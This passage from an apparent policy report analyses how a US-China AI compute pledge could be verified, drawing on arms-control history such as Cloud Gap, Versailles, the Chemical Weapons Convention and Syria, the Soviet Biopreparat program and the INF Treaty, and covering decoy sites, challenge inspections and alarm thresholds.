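| Look at the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also use radiation instruments | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

At the lowest level of access, the inspectors called 97 percent of the fakes real, but only 85 percent of the real weapons. An analyst who thought there was a 30 percent chance of a weapon should have raised that to 33 percent after such a team called it real. That perverse result is probably partly due to chance, but it suggests that the verdict was worthless. With X-rays, the same verdict would have lowered the estimate to 15 percent. Doubling the size of a team made little difference.

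The percentages depend heavily on how the organisers set up the test. They built the fakes to pass at particular levels of access, expecting inspectors to catch none at the lowest level and 75 percent at the highest. They also told inspectors to call a weapon real unless they had a reason not to. The trade-off between confidence and secrecy depends less on the setup, because inspectors could not examine a weapon more closely without learning how it worked. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. In a follow-up exercise, evaluators who could examine all the components made no mistakes, though some were only 99 percent sure that the weapons would explode with full force.

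The inspectors did much worse in the laboratory. They analysed samples of uranium and plutonium with equipment that the hosts controlled, and the hosts tampered with 187 of the 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment broke down or somebody made a mistake. In one case, a technician remarked in front of them that someone had changed a part in an instrument the night before. The hosts got better at cheating as the test went on, and the last inspection team, three experienced laboratory scientists, caught none of the twelve attempts. Long contact gives observers more chances to hear a careless remark, but it also lets the hosts practise cheating.

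The agency therefore recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they controlled completely. For AI, the equivalent would be to test a rival's models on computers the host had not prepared, using problems the host had not seen. Observers who relied on the AI laboratory's own test scores would be in the same position as the scientists in 1967.

Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, thought the test addressed an unimportant question. According to a memo to the commissioners, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), the US government had already decided that it wouldn't matter whether the weapons were real, as long as each side handed over the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium. A side that put the right material into a fake would give up just as much as if the weapon were real.

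AI negotiators could use the same idea. A pledge could require each side to put an agreed number of working chips into storage that both sides guard, so observers would not have to judge whether a laboratory was the main one. A state could not cheat by handing over chips from a decoy program, since it would still lose the use of them. But each side could train whatever it liked on its remaining chips, so the pledge would slow a rival down without holding it to any limit.

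### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927. Both before and after they left, the armed forces kept up their skills under civilian cover and abroad. Future military pilots learned at commercial flying schools. German submarine designers worked for a Dutch company in The Hague that sold their plans to other navies. The army called its experimental tanks tractors, and from the mid-1920s it ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union.

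Much of this cover was genuine. An inspector would have seen the flying schools training airline pilots, and would have had to work out what else the graduates could do. The Soviet Union later hid biological weapons work inside a civilian organisation in a similar way. The cover would be even better for AI, because a cloud company that rents out chips by day could use the same chips to train a forbidden model at night.

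The German program did not stay secret for long. In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. The next year, the film company Phoebus got into financial trouble, and a newspaper discovered that the navy had secretly invested in it. The money came from a hidden fund, missed by the inspectors, that also paid for rearmament.

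Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles as an early case of the pattern they expect from China, in which one side obeys the treaty while the other side's government helps its people evade it. Versailles shows how a state can preserve a banned capability inside permitted businesses, and how hard it is to object when each business has a lawful purpose. But Dodge and Hochberg also note that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the political will to punish them, so it is a poor example of successful deception.

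### Decoys that exaggerate

A state may also stage a program to look stronger than it is. In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 1994 that the Defense Department had planned a deception for the early tests. If the interceptor passed close to its target but missed, an explosive charge on the target would go off, and the Soviet sensors monitoring the tests would record what looked like a hit. The aim was to influence Soviet spending and arms control talks.

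The interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. The army dropped the plan before June 1984, when an interceptor hit its target. Former officials told *The New York Times* in 1993 that the program had rigged this test as well, and that the deception had misled Congress. The investigators found no evidence of that, but found that the army had made the target easier to detect by heating it.

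This case doesn't fit the Bayesian example well, because the example assumes that the host doesn't influence the search. In 1984 the Soviet Union was using its own instruments, not relying on a guided tour, and the plan was designed to fool those instruments. Similarly, a government that knows when satellites pass overhead can stage a data center for them.

With AI, a state might not even need to stage a decoy. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capability. An announcement of a giant data center may be enough to alarm them. Its owners may only want to attract investors or please a minister, but under a pledge, the other side might mistake the exaggeration for a breach and break the pledge itself.

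Exaggerated programs are at least easier to expose than hidden ones, because the verifier knows which site to check for power and heat.

### Decoys that exhaust inspectors

A third use of decoys is to waste inspectors' time. Suppose a verifier may make 20 inspections a year, and the host has hidden a cluster in one of 100 buildings that look equally suspicious. Inspecting buildings at random gives the verifier a 20 percent chance of finding it that year. If the host puts up 300 more buildings with large chillers and no chips, the chance falls to 5 percent.

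Checking power use would rule out empty buildings, unless the host burned electricity in them. Using 40 megawatts for a year comes to about 350 gigawatt-hours, or $28 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A company would hesitate to spend that on a decoy, but a government could afford it at a dozen sites. The government would have more trouble faking chip deliveries and the staff who repair the chips.

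An inspector can recognise an empty hall in minutes, so negotiators could allow many brief inspections and a few long audits. They could also require the host to show that its empty buildings are empty. Baker notes that nuclear treaties have required states to display certain items to inspectors or satellites, in some cases by opening a roof. In 1979 the United States planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to attack. The shelters were designed with roof openings so that Soviet satellites could periodically confirm that there were only 200 missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan, but it shows that a state can use decoys to protect against an attack and still let a rival check the total.

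### Tests for a decoy

A verifier who suspects a decoy can check whether the laboratory fits the state's declared effort. A mismatch proves little by itself, because it could have an innocent explanation.

| What to compare | What might suggest a decoy | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the laboratory and in the national balance | Many chips have no known user | Ordinary businesses use most AI chips |
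| Power drawn and training reported | The site uses far more or far less than its reported work needs | Experiments, customers' requests, idle chips |
| Known researchers and the staff list | The country's best people work somewhere else, and nobody will say where | They joined competitors or left the field |
| State spending and the laboratory's budget | Large sums go to projects with no visible product | Waste, corruption or unrelated secret work |
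| Model quality and computing power | The models are much worse or much better than they should be | Poor management, or distillation from a stronger model |

Model quality is the most interesting of these, because the verifier can measure it directly. Suppose a laboratory has 200,000 H100s, which could perform about 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but its best model is only as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP to train a year ago. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at between 2 and 50 times a year, so training such a model would now take between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips could therefore have done at least 14 times as much work as the model needed. Experiments and customers might account for much of the difference, since OpenAI uses most of its computing power for them. But if the verifier has seen few of either, it should investigate what else the chips were used for.

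If a small laboratory keeps producing models that are better than its own experiments can explain, someone may be supplying them from elsewhere. Observers who had followed the training from the start would notice this sooner than visitors who saw only the finished model.

A state that knew the list of tests could prepare for each of them. Physicists have the same difficulty when verifying warheads. They can check an object for a set of attributes, such as the right isotopes, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) explains that the set may be incomplete, in which case a hoax may pass every test. Comparing the object with a genuine warhead avoids this problem, but no such standard exists for a country's leading AI laboratory. A verifier could only compare the laboratory with its own past or with the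 verifier's own laboratories, which may work quite differently.

Who chooses what the observers see therefore matters a great deal. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes picking the reference warhead at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base. This is convincing because the host could be fairly sure of passing off a fake only if it had already put fakes on most of its missiles, and so disarmed itself.

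Random choice would help with AI sites as well. Suppose a state declares 40 data centers and has prepared four of them for inspection. If the state picks three for inspectors to visit, they will see only prepared sites. If the inspectors pick three at random, the chance that all three are prepared is 1 in 2,470. To be safe, the state would have to prepare all 40, and the simplest way to do that is to keep the pledge at every one. Inspectors choosing among declared sites would still miss any undeclared ones.

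Negotiators can also write the pledge so that observers do not have to decide which program is the main one. Baker notes that some nuclear treaties reduced the number of inspections needed by limiting the number and size of certain facilities or restricting where a state could keep certain equipment. Confining large AI training runs to dedicated sites could also reduce inspections, and would protect unrelated secrets. A large run anywhere else would then be a breach whether or not it belonged to the state's main program, though the verifier would still have to find it.

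### What a convincing decoy costs

A decoy meant to pass for a leading laboratory needs a lot of chips, and China is short of them. To illustrate the 16-to-1 American advantage, suppose China has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, the United States has 16 million, and a laboratory needs 300,000 to look like a leader. The decoy would tie up 30 percent of China's chips but about 2 percent of America's.

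The hidden program needs chips too, so scarcity is a fair safeguard against a secret attempt to take the lead, but it hardly protects against a small breach. To match a frontier model of 2026, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the hidden program would need some 380,000 H100s for 100 days. Together with the decoy, that would take more than two thirds of China's supply. Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers would have to make do with the rest, and outsiders would probably notice the shortage. To slightly exceed the 10^26 FLOP ceiling, the hidden program would need only 29,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the supply.

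A decoy project would compete for chips that are already scarce for Chinese developers. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) found that limited computing power forced them to trade off near-term progress on models against building resilience to sanctions.

The cost may be lower than these figures suggest, because a decoy can be an ordinary AI company that earns money, trains engineers and makes discoveries that the hidden program copies. The state would then let an existing company keep operating under observation instead of diverting 300,000 chips to a sham, and the only extra expense would be the hidden site. The cheapest decoy is probably an honest company whose managers don't know that the state is using it as a decoy.

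Talent is harder to duplicate than chips. If half of China's leading researchers moved to a hidden program, the visible laboratories would suffer and foreign colleagues would notice their absence. But China has a better supply of researchers than of chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. The hidden program may also need fewer researchers over time. Amodei thinks that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A state could secretly copy a good research model far more easily than it could recruit another two hundred scientists, and nobody would notice an absence because the original would still be in place.

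### Open and closed societies

Dodge and Hochberg are surely right that a secret is easier to keep in China than in the United States. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, notes that Chinese AI companies have faced less public scrutiny than American ones and fewer demands from whistleblowing employees. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, because one might go unreported.

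The difference affects the search much more than the visit. Suppose each government starts with a 30 percent suspicion of the other, and both teams of observers report a clean visit. Chinese analysts can read American building permits, company accounts, court filings and newspapers, so suppose their search has a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden American program, while the American search in China has a 40 percent chance of finding a Chinese one. If neither search finds anything, Beijing's suspicion falls to about 4 percent and Washington's only to 19 percent. Washington then has good reason to be much less satisfied than Beijing, even though both carried out the same deal with equal numbers of observers.

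Still, the United States can keep secrets. Its air force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for several years before admitting in 1988 that the aircraft existed. American law could enforce a treaty only if a violation came before a court, and a classified program might never get there. Beijing might also reason that the United States has enough chips to spare some for a decoy. Chinese analysts could therefore defend starting with a suspicion above 30 percent, or expecting their search to find less.

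Germany in the 1920s also does not fit neatly into the division between open and closed societies. It was a democracy with a parliament and a free press, yet it cheated on the Treaty of Versailles. Its openness helped expose the cheating sooner, but the people who revealed it took a risk. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison because his magazine had reported on the secret air force. A pledge that relied on whistleblowers would have to protect them in both countries, but each government could do little to protect whistleblowers in the other country.

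Washington would probably ask for more access in China than it was willing to give at home, and Beijing would call this unfair. Negotiators might do better to give both states the same right, choosing one that would help more the side that can see less. The obvious choice is the right to enter the other's undeclared sites. This would help Washington more, because a Chinese analyst can often learn about an American building without going inside it.

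## Demanding entry to a suspect site: the chemical and biological record

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place it suspects on another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The treaty came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and has 193 members. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although Syria, a member since 2013, hid part of its arsenal for over a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

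### Declarations and routine inspections

Each member of the chemical treaty declares its weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle chemicals a weapons maker could use. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much peaceful use they have. Sarin, a nerve agent, is in Schedule 1 because it has almost no peaceful use. Thiodiglycol, in Schedule 2, is used in ballpoint ink, but a chemist can also turn it into mustard gas. Phosgene, in Schedule 3, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty also covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

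Britain declares its chemical plants every year, and most of them are eligible for inspection, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at ordinary chemical plants (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). About 5,000 sites worldwide are open to these inspections, so at that rate the average site would be inspected once every 25 years.

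### The rules for a challenge inspection

Routine inspections test whether a state's declarations are correct, and the treaty's drafters added challenge inspections to test whether they are complete. A state requests one from the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council, naming the site and explaining its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, which it can do only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives these rules in full.

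The host then has deadlines to meet, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The table counts them from when the host learns which site is under suspicion, and assumes the inspectors land as soon as the rules allow.

| Hours after the host learns the site | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land in the country |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
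| 48 | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter, and they start their own watch |
| 120 | The host lets them in |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that wants to delay can keep inspectors outside for five days, including three spent arguing about where the perimeter runs. For the first day, nobody has to record what leaves the site. After that, inspectors still may not search people or their private cars as they leave.

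Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which means the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and allow samples to be tested only for listed chemicals. The host may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to inspect instead of showing them all. If it withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that it isn't hiding a breach.

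### Why nobody has asked

One explanation for why challenge inspections go unused is that the violator has a great-power patron, as *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* observes (a 2026 post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre). Russia was Syria's patron, but it couldn't have stopped an inspection. In July 2020 the council approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, so even if all 12 members that withheld support had voted to block one, they would have been 19 short. A patron is more useful after an inspection, when it can veto penalties in the UN Security Council.

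Patronage does not explain the case of Iran either. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons program but never asked for an inspection. A more likely reason is that an inspection might find nothing. With five days' warning, a cheating state can clear out a small laboratory and then announce that international inspectors have vindicated it. The accuser also has to disclose the information behind its suspicion, which may help the cheating state identify informants.

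The accuser might also face a request for inspection in return. American law has let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds since 1998, which suggests that Washington took this possibility seriously. A member can also take one of the treaty's gentler steps and demand an explanation within ten days. Many governments would rather do that than make a public accusation they may not be able to prove.

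The council's 2013 decision on Syria let the OPCW inspect any site that a member named as part of the program, without a formal challenge. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should nevertheless have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. The proposal has legal merit but is less persuasive as a way to find weapons, because OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the three targets, the Barzah research center in Damascus, in November 2017 and seen nothing that broke the treaty.

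No single explanation covers every case, but in all of them the accuser was sure to face drawbacks for a doubtful gain. States do use short-notice inspections when asking for one is routine. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, gave its members yearly quotas of inspections, including some outside declared sites, so a member could request one without accusing anyone.

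### Syria, 2013 to 2026

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. After the United States threatened air strikes and Russia also applied pressure, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14. It declared 1,300 tons of chemical weapons, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Other countries shipped the chemicals out in 2014 and destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

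The inspectors soon noticed inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 on, they listed 26 issues, of which they had resolved only seven by May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) warns that the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

Syria also kept using chemical weapons. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the organisation had formally accused a member of using such weapons. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote.

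OPCW inspectors knew for ten years that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was wrong, but they couldn't say what was missing until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information pointing to more than 100 others. By May 2026 the new authorities had let inspectors visit over 20 of them and interview scientists from the old program.

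Evidence disappeared even when the host was willing. In August 2025 former weapons experts told OPCW inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place, but fighting and security checks delayed the visit until January 27, 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that they had been taken away on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found only parts that may have come from cylinders. The government opened an investigation.

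In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites in Syria. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Army Times, 2026) adds that the bombs matched those used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah. Russia's delegate at the Security Council was unconvinced and said the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*.

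In July the council restored Syria's rights by consensus, Eyon (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. Inspectors are still searching, and in early November a team found what is probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts his country will ever have a completely accurate declaration.

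The list of 26 issues is the useful part of this record for an AI verifier. Without entering any secret sites, inspectors compared documents, samples and interviews and established that the declaration was incomplete. This gave other governments a sound reason to distrust it, although inspectors got the weapons only because a government lost a civil war.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. Negotiators worked from 1995 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.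 Agreement was also harder because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but it also employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but the anthrax had come from a military laboratory. It took until the 1990s for the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues to show that the victims had been downwind of it.

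Biopreparat remained secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a program far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. In January 1991, after pressure from London and Washington, the Soviet government let American and British experts into four Biopreparat sites. The Soviets had cleaned up the sites beforehand. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors noticed marks on the walls of a steel test chamber that looked like explosive damage, but their hosts said a workman's hammer had made them. The visitors left convinced that the program was offensive, but they had no evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic.

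A Soviet team toured American sites that December. The team included Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had helped prepare the deception. He later wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons program, but that colleagues on the tour told Moscow the opposite.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the program had existed. The United States, Britain and Russia then agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other. Western teams visited Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones soon afterwards, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits then stopped. The next step was to open military laboratories, but the governments couldn't agree on the terms. Russia wanted as much access as it gave, and it still has not let Western inspectors into its three main military laboratories.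 The drug companies also disliked having foreign officials in their factories.

The visits were reciprocal but reassured nobody. Each side arrived suspicious and found equipment with more than one possible use. Alibek's tour also suggests that some visitors will report a violation whatever they see.

### What would carry over to data centers

AI is easier to inspect than the chemical industry in one respect, the number of large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. An inspectorate making 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does, could visit all of them in two to seven years, but it would need 50 to 150 years to visit the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts.

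The harder problem is speed, because most of the evidence in a data center would not survive the chemical treaty's five-day wait. Nerve agents, by contrast, leave residues that last for years, and in August 2025 OPCW inspectors found traces of a chemical agent in buried, rotting barrels.

| What inspectors might look for | How fast a host could remove or disguise it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
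| A forbidden training run in progress | Minutes, by switching the chips to other work | Electricity and network records, if somebody else holds them |
| A finished model of one terabyte | 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit link, less to erase | Copies the inspectors don't know about |
| 290 H100s, enough to break MIRI's ceiling | A few hours and one lorry | Empty racks |
| 29,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP | A day or more, with a large crew and some 25 lorries | The substation and cooling plant |

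The third and fourth rows assume eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kg each. The removal times are rough, but they suggest that a challenge inspection could expose a big undeclared site, because the host can't hide a 40-megawatt substation in five days and would have to explain why it had built one. The inspection probably couldn't recover a model, since an engineer could walk out with the weights on a drive, and the chemical rules would forbid inspectors to look for it.

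Some of those rules would have to change for data centers. A chemical inspector doesn't usually need the host's computers, so logging them off protects secrets without hindering the inspection much. In a data center, the inspector is there to examine the computers. Negotiators could instead let the host blank every screen, provided inspectors could still read serial numbers and measure power. They could also require the host to keep the site running and its logs intact from the moment it receives the request, so a sudden shutdown would be a breach.

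The delay before entry could also be much shorter. If inspectors lived in the host country, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, they wouldn't need 12 hours' notice and a flight. Counting chips at an unregistered site requires less access than searching a chemical plant, so there are fewer reasons to spend three days at the perimeter. Daley wants any AI agreement to include a rapid challenge process, because a regime that finds a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so even a five-day wait could leave time to interrupt it if suspicion arose early enough.

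A deal between two countries would also need a different way to stop abusive requests, because the chemical treaty relies on a vote that excludes both the accuser and the accused, and there would be no other members to cast it.

### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would take the decision to inspect away from governments. Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, where they studied a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They suggest a new international organisation that would continuously monitor electricity grids, semiconductor exports, patterns of cloud use and any data that companies volunteered. An anomaly in computing use would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to accuse another.

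An automatic trigger for inspections is a sensible answer to the record of the chemical treaty. The OPCW's own staff can't start an inspection of a suspect site. When allegations of chemical attacks emerged from Sudan's civil war, the director-general told the council in March 2026 that the secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" and that the matter rested with the members. Washington and Beijing would each have reasons to keep quiet about a suspicion, such as an approaching summit. An automatic trigger would start the inspection regardless, and the accused would have less reason to take offence.

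But Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the trigger for later, and governments would argue over it. Suppose, as before, that the United States has 16 million H100 equivalents and China has 1 million. If any unexplained use of 50,000 chips triggered an inspection, honest American companies would set it off far more often than Chinese ones because they have more chips. If the trigger were 5 percent of a country's total, China could hide fewer than 50,000 chips and the United States almost 800,000. Each government would favor the rule that suited it, and both could defend their choice on technical grounds.

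The proposal also doesn't discuss false alarms, which could easily overwhelm the inspectors. At the daily rate of 0.1 percent from Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulations, a network watching 1,000 data centers would raise 365 false alarms a year, nearly twice the number of industry inspections the OPCW manages. If one site broke the pledge for a month and the system caught it on 87 percent of days, about 26 of the year's 391 alarms would be genuine, or 7 percent.

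The organisation could cut the number of needless inspections by waiting for three alarms in a row at the same site. A month-long run would still almost certainly trigger an inspection. The rule would nearly eliminate needless inspections if false alarms occurred at random, but an honest company whose normal work has the same rhythm as training would set off the alarm every day. After a few wasted visits, the inspectors would probably exempt that company, and its data center would become a good place to hide a forbidden run.

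With each false alarm, the host's rival learns something about a site that was keeping the pledge, and the owner loses business if the inspection interrupts its work. Stopping 100,000 H100s for the 84 hours that the chemical treaty allows would cost about $17 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. A government could also cause false alarms on purpose to keep the inspectors busy elsewhere.

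Much of the data would come from the host's utilities and cloud companies, which the government could order to falsify their reports. A state that knew the formula could keep its secret program just under the threshold, but neither state would accept a formula it wasn't allowed to see. A site that generates its own power and appears in no export record would produce no anomaly.

A quota would avoid several of these difficulties. Each side could have, say, 20 short-notice inspections a year at sites of its choosing, with no reason given. It could pick some using the anomaly data and a few at random, so that the host couldn't tell whether a visit was prompted by a satellite picture, an informant or chance. The number of inspections would stay fixed however many alarms the system raised, and the two governments wouldn't have to agree on a threshold. They would still need to agree in advance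 that the host must let inspectors in, since no trigger or quota can force it to.

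## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

After a year of monitoring, a verifier may have a chip count that is slightly off, some odd power readings, an informant who may be lying and 20 inspections that found nothing. None of this proves whether the rival has cheated. Officials still have to decide, and they could miss a breach or accuse a state that has kept its word.

### Combining weak checks

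Suppose a verifier runs five checks every month, using satellite pictures, power readings, customs records, interviews and intercepted messages. Each has a 30 percent chance of catching a state that is cheating. If the checks are independent,

chance that at least one catches the cheat = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 83 percent

A single deception can undo much of this. If the state hides its cluster inside an aluminium smelter, the smelter provides an innocent explanation for the heat, the electricity and the freight. The first three checks then succeed or fail together, so they count as only one check, and the chance of catching the cheat falls to 1 − 0.7^3, or 66 percent. If the deception defeats all three every time, only the interviews and intercepts can catch the cheat, and the chance is 51 percent. A verifier with money for one more check should therefore choose one that the smelter would not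 affect. Another independent check at 30 percent would raise the 66 percent to 76, while a second satellite might add nothing.

More checks mean more false alarms. If a verifier runs five independent checks a month, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising an alarm, an honest state will set off at least one alarm in 23 percent of months. If the verifier makes an accusation after every alarm, that state has a 95 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year. Waiting for two or three alarms in the same month would reduce false accusations, but the verifier would miss more cheating.

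| Alarms needed | Cheat accused in a given month | Honest state accused in a given month | Chance an accusation is right, if one state in ten cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 23% | 29% |
| 2 | 47% | 2% | 70% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 94% |

The table assumes that the five checks are independent, but false alarms can be linked. For example, a heatwave can make a compliant data center run its cooling harder, which sets off both the satellite and the power checks.

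Requiring two alarms before acting cuts the chance of detecting a forbidden run in its first month from 83 percent to 47. Over three months, the two-alarm rule would still catch 85 percent of cheats if each month's chance were independent. But a forbidden run may last only 100 days, so a government that needs 70 days to respond can only make use of an alarm in the first month. Which row a government should choose depends on how long it needs to respond and on whether it would rather miss a breach or wreck a pledge that the other side was keeping.

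### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

American governments have argued since the 1970s about how good the evidence must be. Woolf (2011) recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that officials in the SALT talks with the Soviet Union called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. A treaty could meet this standard even if a few missiles went undetected, as long as they made no difference to the balance of power.

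The Reagan administration thought this was too lenient. It believed that the Soviets broke treaty provisions even when they gained nothing militarily, and that the United States would suffer politically if it let them. Its new standard, effective verification, also covered violations that called only for a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written at the time, describes the new standard as stricter, with more emphasis on on-site inspection.

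However, the two standards were much alike when administrations had to defend a treaty in the Senate. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, spoke about the new INF Treaty at the National Press Club in December 1987, in a speech included in the file that accompanies the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that the treaty met the standard of effective verification, but admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. He thought this tolerable because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, so the missiles would gradually become useless.

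Senators soon had to decide whether they agreed. The Soviet Union had declared 650 SS-20 missiles. The CIA and the State Department raised their estimate from between 550 and 600 to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. According to a *New York City Tribune* story in the same file, which relies on unnamed sources, the defense secretary pressed the agency's director to lower his number and the director refused. Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviets of concealing as many as 300 missiles. Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary who supported the treaty, told Helms that he didn't know whether the extra missiles existed, but that they would soon be unreliable if they did.

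The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, even though US intelligence agencies' estimates of how many missiles the Soviets had differed by hundreds. Most senators decided that this uncertainty was acceptable. No hidden Soviet stock of SS-20s has been found since.

Nitze's argument is much weaker for AI. A state can test a hidden model indoors and could use it to help build a better one, and the weights don't deteriorate. A small breach could therefore grow in importance, whereas a hidden missile loses value. Negotiators would have to say what counts as a significant breach of an AI pledge, and a few hundred chips above a ceiling might matter more in three years than on the day a state hides them.

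The standard has also changed with the political climate. In 1987 American negotiators wanted an X-ray machine at a Soviet factory gate. The Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in 2002, had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. The administration pointed out that inspections under an older treaty, START, would continue, but Woolf notes that these could not establish how many warheads counted under the new treaty. American demands had fallen, even though monitoring technology had improved in those 15 years, because officials no longer feared that Russia would cheat.

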